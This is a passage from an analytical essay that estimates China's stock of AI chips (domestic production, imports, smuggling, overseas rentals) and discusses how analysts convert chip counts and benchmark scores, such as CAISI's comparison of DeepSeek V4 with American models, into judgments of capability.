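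Other estimates of Huawei's production differ widely. US officials said Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for that year. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, expected that Huawei could make "millions of chips" in the year before HBM became the bottleneck. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that a million Nvidia H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could manufacture in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this implies that China could make only about 250,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000.

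Each figure supports somebody's preferred policy, but some of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A 910C contains two pieces of logic silicon, so a count of pieces is double a count of finished chips. "Made in China" is also ambiguous. Engineers who took a 910C apart found logic from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from South Korea. Counting only what Chinese factories could make from Chinese parts gives a far lower figure than counting everything Huawei ships.

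Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful of these because readers can see its parts and change them. It also agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. But the Journal's figure is Huawei's expectation, and half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plan for one chip, so neither figure is a count of chips that customers have received.

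### Chips bought legally

ChinaTalk estimates legal imports at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most certain of the four figures, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100, a 2020 Nvidia chip that China could buy freely until October 2022. Nvidia sold it worldwide, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how many went to China. After the controls began, Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and sales of those chips are easier to trace.

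In January 2026 the US government began to consider licenses for H200 chips, and IFP estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips. That would be more than twice the compute of all earlier legal imports. But at the end of May, investingLive (2026) reported that no chips had arrived, although Nvidia had its licenses and about ten Chinese buyers had clearance. Chinese regulators had not approved the purchases because Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic chips. An analyst who counted licenses as imports would have overcounted by as much as a million H100e.

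### Chips smuggled into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. Epoch AI reasons that smugglers must get every chip out of the legal supply chain and sell it to someone in China. Each step leaves its own evidence, so Epoch AI makes a separate estimate of the total from each.

The analysts compiled criminal charges and press investigations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025. The cases range from a college student with six A100s to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China or in a warehouse somewhere else. The cases total about 280,000 H100e.

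That sum includes some false allegations and some diverted chips that never reached China, but it also omits the many cases that investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted compute, most likely about a quarter. It runs a simulation that repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from its plausible range and calculates the total. The spread of the results gives the range of the estimate.

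A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on the detection rate. Assuming that three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, and taking 20 percent off everything for false reports, leaves about 150,000 H100e. The true total is then about 600,000 if investigators detected a quarter of the trade, 1.5 million if they detected 10 percent, and 190,000 if they detected 80 percent. Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives almost the same result, with a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and the figure of a quarter comes from tax evasion, where authorities catch about that share, and from corporate fraud, where they catch a third.

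The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 vendors in 2024, and each could sell from 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips a year, the total would be 120,000. The simulation also allows for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

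Epoch AI averages the two simulations to get its headline estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is proportionally narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The methods are not fully independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and some of the servers that journalists saw on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

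Two other estimates are lower, though well within Epoch AI's ranges for the same periods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale, but the researchers called that figure unreliable. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e through 2025. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from the same study. The estimates are also sensitive to new information. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public.

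Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them than a Malaysian exporter does. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of the servers may not have been for AI. Still, 180,000 H100e through one country fits a total of several hundred thousand better than a total near zero.

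Nvidia, by contrast, said in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The criminal charges since then make it hard to believe that no chips were being diverted, whatever Nvidia knew at the time.

Individual discoveries are of little use for estimating the total. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips, a restricted generation, in Chinese AI models. This is evidence that Chinese developers used such chips somewhere, but it doesn't show how many. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, that show Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting 32 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for about $65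 million. The servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner. At eight chips to a server, the deal covers 256 chips, or about 650 H100e. Epoch AI's median is about a thousand times as large.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them over the internet. Until November 2026 US rules generally allowed this, so renters needed no license and left no export record. Cloud companies know who their customers are but keep that information confidential. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say. The amount of rented compute also changes whenever a customer signs or cancels a contract,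 even though no chips move.

Nobody has published a measured figure for rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which would make rented chips the largest of the four flows. ChinaTalk listed known and reported projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. It gave each project a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the sum to allow for unreported projects. The multiplier is a guess, like the detection rate in the smuggling studies, but even less evidence supports it.

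Chips that Chinese companies own abroad belong in the same category. For about a year from May 2025, the Commerce Department did not enforce a license requirement on their foreign subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware reported that subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the number unclear. The department announced on May 31, 2026, that it would enforce the requirement, but data centers could keep using the chips they already had. ChinaTalk's estimate already includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so adding the subsidiaries' purchases would count many chips twice.

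The US government was also short of information. In August 2026, a federal agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In the best-known allegation about offshore chips, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." A week earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models. Kratsios did not say that Moonshot had trained K3 in Thailand, and The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* points out that he published no evidence. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely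 unfounded," according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

Accounts differ on where Moonshot trained the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* summarizes reporting by The Information, whose unnamed sources said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips belonging to two companies inside China. Neither company had enough, the sources said, so Moonshot's engineers had to link servers in separate data centers. Both accounts could be true, since a developer may use several sites. The location affects the count because chips in Thailand belong under rented capacity and Blackwells in China under smuggling. An analyst who added both sets of chips might count one training run twice.

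The delay in sending data over long distances is an unconvincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another, and a developer can deliver the training data in advance. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of people carrying suitcases of storage drives abroad for this purpose. Rules on moving data out of China may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

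The US government may get better information about rented chips. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for most shipments of such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. The government would learn from license applications who rents how much compute, at least from operators that comply. Other operators may start hiding rentals they used to conduct openly.

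### How units mislead

Chinese officials publish compute totals in petaflops or exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). A commenter on ChinaTalk's article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. As with Hohhot's total, it is unclear which numerical precision this figure refers to. An H100 performs about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers and about two on 8-bit numbers, so the national total equals about 1.6 million H100e at 16-bit precision or 800,000 at 8-bit.

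The higher reading fits the other evidence better. ChinaTalk's three flows of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e. But a national total may mix figures measured at different numerical precisions. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs two petaflops on 4-bit numbers and one on 8-bit numbers, and if each operator chooses which figure to report, the sum means very little. It is also unclear whether an official total would include smuggled chips.

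Units of power cause similar confusion. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis had tracked more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* turned this into "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. The newer chips at Colossus 2 need more than two kilowatts each, including their share of the other equipment. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 700,000 chips, less than half the Tom's Hardware figure. Stan cites SemiAnalysis for "hundreds of thousands" of smuggled chips, which fits the lower number.

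Those 700,000 chips would equal about 1.75 million H100e, because each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. If the smugglers had moved only H100s, which need about 1.3 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million of them. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000. The SemiAnalysis total probably includes chips that arrived in 2026, which would explain some of the difference, but the total is still a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's range seriously.

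Even H100e can be misleading, because it measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slow arithmetic and fast memory. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore count as only 224,000 H100s, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model for users, according to ChinaTalk. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory speed. With Chinese HBM alone, its 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, compared with 1 percent in arithmetic.

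### The national total

ChinaTalk gives its total of 2.8 million H100e a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. These limits are almost exactly the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its four estimates. That is too wide for a 90 percent range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the range shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

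A companion article in ChinaTalk worked from demand, estimating how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match encouraged the authors, and it does make a tenfold error less likely. But each method could easily be off by half, so a match this close is mostly luck. The supply-side article's author says he would be shocked if his figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

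The table below uses Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling and ChinaTalk's estimates of the other flows. Chips physically in China come to about two million H100e, and rented capacity adds another million. Comparisons between countries should subtract that million from the countries that host the chips, mostly in Southeast Asia. Smuggled and rented chips make up 55 percent of the total. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts their share at almost half.

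The figures mostly run to the end of 2025 and are already out of date. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone would nearly double the first row. The figures also exclude chips that have burned out.

Smuggling and rentals, the two least visible flows, account for about nine tenths of the variance in the total if the errors are unrelated. Smuggling has the widest estimated range because the detection rate is uncertain. The range for rentals is nearly as wide and has weaker evidence behind it, so the true uncertainty there may be greater. Better estimates of Huawei's factories, which get most of the attention, would hardly narrow the range for the total.

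| Flow | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Largest source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | chip speeds and numbers sold |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of A100 sales |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | share of smuggling that nobody detects |
| Rented or owned abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | unreported projects and private contracts |
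| Total | about 3 million | 2.4–4.3 million if errors are unrelated; 1.8–5.1 million if all run the same way | smuggling and rentals |

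## Turning a chip count into an estimate of capability

An analyst with an accurate chip count can still badly misjudge what the chips will produce. The total of about three million H100e counts every chip at its peak speed, which real chips never sustain. Some chips have no customer, many are used to answer users' questions, and even those training a new model spend much of their time waiting for data.

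### Twice the burden, the same weapons

The CIA made this kind of mistake about Soviet defense spending. Moscow's published budget was too small to believe, so the agency's economists made their own estimate by multiplying other analysts' counts of weapons and troops by prices. They used American prices to compare Soviet and American forces, but they needed ruble prices to estimate the burden of defense on the Soviet economy. They had few ruble prices, so they mostly converted from dollars, using old ratios and an assumption about how efficient Soviet arms factories had become.

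*Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles, 1970–1975*, published by the CIA in 1976, roughly doubled the agency's ruble estimate and raised defense's estimated share of Soviet national output from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. New evidence on prices had shown that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the agency's economists had assumed, so the same tanks and missiles were costing the country about twice as much. The CIA had not found many more weapons, and its dollar estimate hardly changed. The new ruble figure was better evidence of weakness than of a buildup, because a country that pays double for the same army has less left for everything else. Some Americans nonetheless took it as proof of a huge buildup.

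The H100e resembles the old dollar figure. It expresses Chinese chips in American terms, which helps in comparing stocks, but what a Chinese developer can do with the chips depends on conditions in China. Evidence on those conditions is about as scarce as evidence on ruble prices was.

### From chips to operations

Analysts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it:

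Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × duration

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. Take a site the size of Huawei's at Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, and suppose that one developer uses all of it for 90 days at 30 percent utilization. The H100's 8-bit peak, on which the unit is based, is 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

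81,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.30 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.7 × 10^26 operations

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and this run would be nearly four times that threshold.

This estimate is probably too high by at least a factor of two, because it uses the chips' 8-bit peak speed, while developers usually state utilization as a share of the 16-bit peak. On an H100, the 16-bit peak is half the 8-bit one. According to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, doesn't support the 8-bit format that some developers now train in. With the 16-bit peak, the estimate for the same site falls to 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

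Published utilization figures can also mislead. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with one of Huawei's large systems, measures utilization against a peak of about 353 trillion operations a second per chip, but the usual figure for a 910C is 752 trillion. The software probably treats each of the chip's two pieces of silicon as a separate device, so an analyst who multiplied the paper's peak by a count of whole chips would underestimate the compute by about half.

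Thirty percent is a reasonable but optimistic figure for utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs, but some recent runs have done worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent on Nvidia's B300 chips when training was going smoothly, and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. The best-known result on Huawei's chips is in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which reports 30 percent on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9 percent on 4,000 before Huawei's engineers tuned the system. The engineers had also chosen the model's structure to suit the chips, and few of Huawei's customers could do as well at first.

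The length of a training run is also an assumption. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and it argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Clusters also lose time to failures, restarts and delays, and Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress for only 40 to 75 percent of a run. On that assumption, the estimate for the 90-day run at Horinger falls again, to between 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

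Even an analyst who gets the definitions right will be unsure of each term. Suppose that the chip count could be off by a factor of 2 either way, utilization by a factor of 2 and duration by a factor of 1.5. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 6. Independent errors partly cancel, and for quantities that multiply, the combined error comes from adding the squares of their logarithms:

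Combined factor = exp √[(ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 2.9

The first answer of 3.7 × 10^26 therefore becomes a range from 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27, about an eightfold spread. In Epoch AI's database of models, the most confident class of estimates allows an error of up to a factor of 3, and the "speculative" class allows a factor of 31. Ranges like these don't account for using the wrong peak speed, which doubles the answer every time.

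### How many chips one training run can get

The calculation also assumed that a single developer had the whole site. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many users, and the national total is also split among many users. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is well over half of what all Chinese companies had combined.

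Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, counted dozens of Chinese developers sharing the country's Ascend chips. They thought this was one reason the chips were unlikely to produce a leading model, even though all the chips together could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year. Developers also can't easily pool their chips, because those from different Chinese makers use different software, network links and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained one model on chips from several makers.

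No public source gives each Chinese company's share of the country's AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the largest cloud company leases a fifth of China's data center capacity. If it also had a fifth of the country's AI compute, it would have 600,000 H100e, about as much as SpaceX's AI division had. Famous developers may have far less. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Those Huawei chips amount to roughly 10,000 H100e, a third of one percent of the national total, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

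Serving users takes a large part of a company's compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research. In China, models processed about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official figures in *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article about a "computing bubble" on the Chinese business site Huxiu. ChinaTalk estimates that business customers account for more of China's inference than any other group, but is unsure how much compute goes to surveillance and to the algorithms that recommend videos and products.

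Most research compute doesn't go into a finished model either. Developers run small experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

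These shares give a rough idea of how little of the national total goes into finished models.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All compute available to Chinese companies | 3,000,000 |
| The largest company's part, if it has a fifth | 600,000 |
| Half of that for research and training | 300,000 |
| 9.6 to 22.6 percent of that for final runs | 29,000–68,000 |

The last row is an average over a year. A company can put most of its research chips into one run for a few months and experiment less during that time, so its biggest model may get several times more chips than the average suggests. Denain and Wu measured spending, and final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do. All the percentages come from other companies or other kinds of capacity, so the table is only an illustration. But the percentages would have to be very different for one company's final runs to use anywhere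 near three million H100e.

### Are the data centers empty?

Reports of idle data centers in China seem to justify cutting the estimate further. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), on the country's 500 AI computing centers, cites a government research institute's finding that customers used only 36.8 percent of the computing time available in 2025. It also describes a hall in western China meant for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, where operators had filled less than a fifth of the racks.

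The institute's figure can't cover the whole country. The time on offer was 3.8 billion chip-hours, or about what 430,000 chips would supply in a year, but Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s alone. The survey must have covered a small part of the country's chips, perhaps those that public centers offer for rent.

Even when an idleness figure is sound, the analyst has to know what it measures. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that disputes the idea of a compute glut, lists five things that people in the industry call utilization: whether the racks have machines in them, whether the machines are on, how hard the chips are working, how much of that work advances a training run, and whether anyone is paying for it.

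Zhang Jin, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, multiplied two of these to get an average of 30 percent. By his account, chips run at 0.6 of their rated speed and carry half of a full load. Only the load figure measures idleness. An analyst who mistook his 30 percent for the share of chips at work, then applied 30 percent utilization to those, would credit the whole stock with 9 percent of its peak speed. Counting the slowness only once gives 15 percent. At Horinger, the analyst could discount the chips a third time, because Epoch AI's count of 81,000 H100e already allows for empty racks.

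Most of the idle chips matter little for the best models. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced chips while older and weaker ones go unused, partly because customers' software won't run on them. Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of its cloud chips are idle. He has a business reason to say so, but Huxiu also puts utilization at the leading platforms at 90 to 95 percent. Everlyn and colleagues call the belief that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption. An estimate of the best Chinese model should deduct little or nothing for idle chips, but an estimate of the country's total AI use should deduct a substantial amount.

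### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has suggested that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since AI work runs on many chips in parallel. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. As a cluster grows, its chips spend more of a training run waiting for one another's results.

Huawei has responded by putting more chips on one fast network. Its current system joins 384, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. But each Huawei chip has less than half the link speed of an Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI. In Huawei's next system, which will have 8,192 chips, data moving between distant chips will have to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much these limits slow training.

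Huawei's software is a bigger handicap. Programmers have used and improved Nvidia's software since 2007, and many find Huawei's newer equivalent unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs, though its peak speed is only a little over three times that of a 910C. If he is right, Horinger's 910Cs can train models about as fast as Nvidia chips totaling 26,000 to 33,000 H100e, and the site has between 2 and 3 percent of Colossus 2's training capacity, rather than the 7 percent calculated from peak speed.

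The two utilization reports suggest a smaller gap, about two to one. At 21 percent utilization, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations a second. At 30 percent, a 910C would do about 225 trillion. The reports cover different models, and one comes from Huawei's own engineers, so they don't refute Cunningham. But estimates of the gap range from twofold to tenfold, so the conversion rate for Chinese chips is as uncertain as the number of chips smuggled into China.

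Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has at least shown that large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them without having to go back to an earlier saved version. The model is competent but well below the best models.

### More capability from the same compute

When a developer publishes enough about a model, analysts can estimate its training compute without knowing anything about the chips:

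Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 10^25 operations. If all the parameters had been active, the run would have taken about 33 times as many.

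Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a better test of what this saves because it is a much stronger model. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used, so he assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat, and the true figure could easily be twice as high. Outside analysts usually estimate about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. K3 is far more capable than GPT-4, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than a bigger run.

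Researchers call this algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a chip count from two years ago understates what the same chips can do today by a factor of eight. Across the full range, that factor runs from about three to 28, which is wider than the uncertainty in the 90-day run. The paper's data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

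Some of a follower's efficiency comes from the leaders. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's figures fit this expectation but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

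### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model that makes the training cost unusually easy to follow. The report says training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, most of it on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The chip-hours are plausible, too. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish the main run in the stated time, the chips had to achieve about 35 percent of their 16-bit peak. That is good but not extraordinary. (Whether DeepSeek was open about all the chips it owned is another matter.)

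The $5.6 million covered one successful run and, according to the report, excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and priced the chips as hourly rentals, although DeepSeek had its own cluster. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4. Blablová and Rahman give the H100's original retail price as $44,000, and at that price 2,048 similar chips would cost $90 million. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research compute, excluding salaries. SemiAnalysis put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion.

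Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the cost of building a Chinese rival to OpenAI. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Investors had other worries too, but they kept hearing the cost of one DeepSeek training run compared with the budgets of whole American companies. The fair comparison was with the cost of an American model's final training run, though V3 would still have looked cheap.

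### Is compute the best single indicator?

The first argument for judging capability by compute is that compute is hard to fake or copy. Ideas spread through papers, job changes and distillation, but a chip can do only one job at a time. Epoch AI doubts that copying lets developers with little compute keep up, because those with more compute can copy too, especially from open-weight models. Algorithmic progress may therefore raise both countries' capabilities without closing the gap much. Developers also need compute to run the experiments that produce new ideas.

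The chip count matters after training, too. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is more capable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium and expect a nation's power to depend on both how many capable AI systems it can run and how good they are. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year but likewise argued that America's larger stock of chips would count for more.

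But compute can rank individual models poorly, as K3 shows. Epoch AI finds that compute predicts test scores well when a developer scales up one family of models, but less well across models with different designs and data. Some of the evidence linking compute to scores is also circular, because Epoch AI may infer a model's training compute from its test scores when the developer discloses little. Epoch AI warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores.

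Compute is a good guide to how much AI a country can run but a poor guide to how good its best model is. It is more useful for setting limits on what the country could have trained. If its chips average 30 percent of their 16-bit peak, with typical interruptions, all of Horinger could repeat K3's main training run in about three weeks, so an analyst can't conclude from a shortage of chips that China is unable to build such a model. A run of 10^27 operations would take the site more than two years, so a report that Huawei had completed one there in 2026 would be doubtful. However, a developer with better methods might not need so large a run.

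## Testing the rival's released models

An analyst can test a rival's best released model directly instead of inferring its quality from chip counts. Testers can give it and American models the same thousands of tasks under the same rules, a comparison that Cold War analysts could rarely make with Soviet weapons.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Three months later CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but did not say how many months behind it was. In 2026 CAISI began to publish this lag, which is the time between a leading model's release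 and the rival's release of a model that tests as its equal.

### Putting models on one scale

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not drop the ones DeepSeek did well on.

Two of the nine are held-out benchmarks, whose questions developers have not been able to train on. If a question is on the internet, its answer may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also tune a model to do well on a famous test. CAISI wrote one of the two, PortBench, itself. The model rewrites a program in a different programming language, and CAISI runs the new version against hidden checks. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of visual puzzles that CAISI describes as "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have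 seen the questions.

Averaging the nine percentages would be a poor way to combine them, because five points mean little on an easy test and a lot on a hard one. CAISI uses item response theory instead, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks:

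p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In this formula θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and p is the chance that the model solves the task. If the two are equal, the chance is one half. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), work out to e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels:

odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = e^(θA − θB)

The ratio is therefore the same for every task. This lets CAISI compare models that took somewhat different tests, as long as the tests overlap. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and gave each field equal weight. It expressed capability in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds.

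DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means V4's odds of solving any given task are about 12 times lower. CAISI's later reports describe the same kind of scale as a tenfold change in odds per 400 points, which would make V4's odds 14 times lower. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 should solve it about 7 percent of the time. But if GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 percent of the time, V4 should still solve it nearly 90 percent of the time, so the two models look almost equal on an easy enough test.

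### Eight months or two

V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. DeepSeek's technical report suggested a much smaller lag. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 scored about as well as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about 2 months old.

Some of CAISI's individual results show how both comparisons could be accurate.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
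|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
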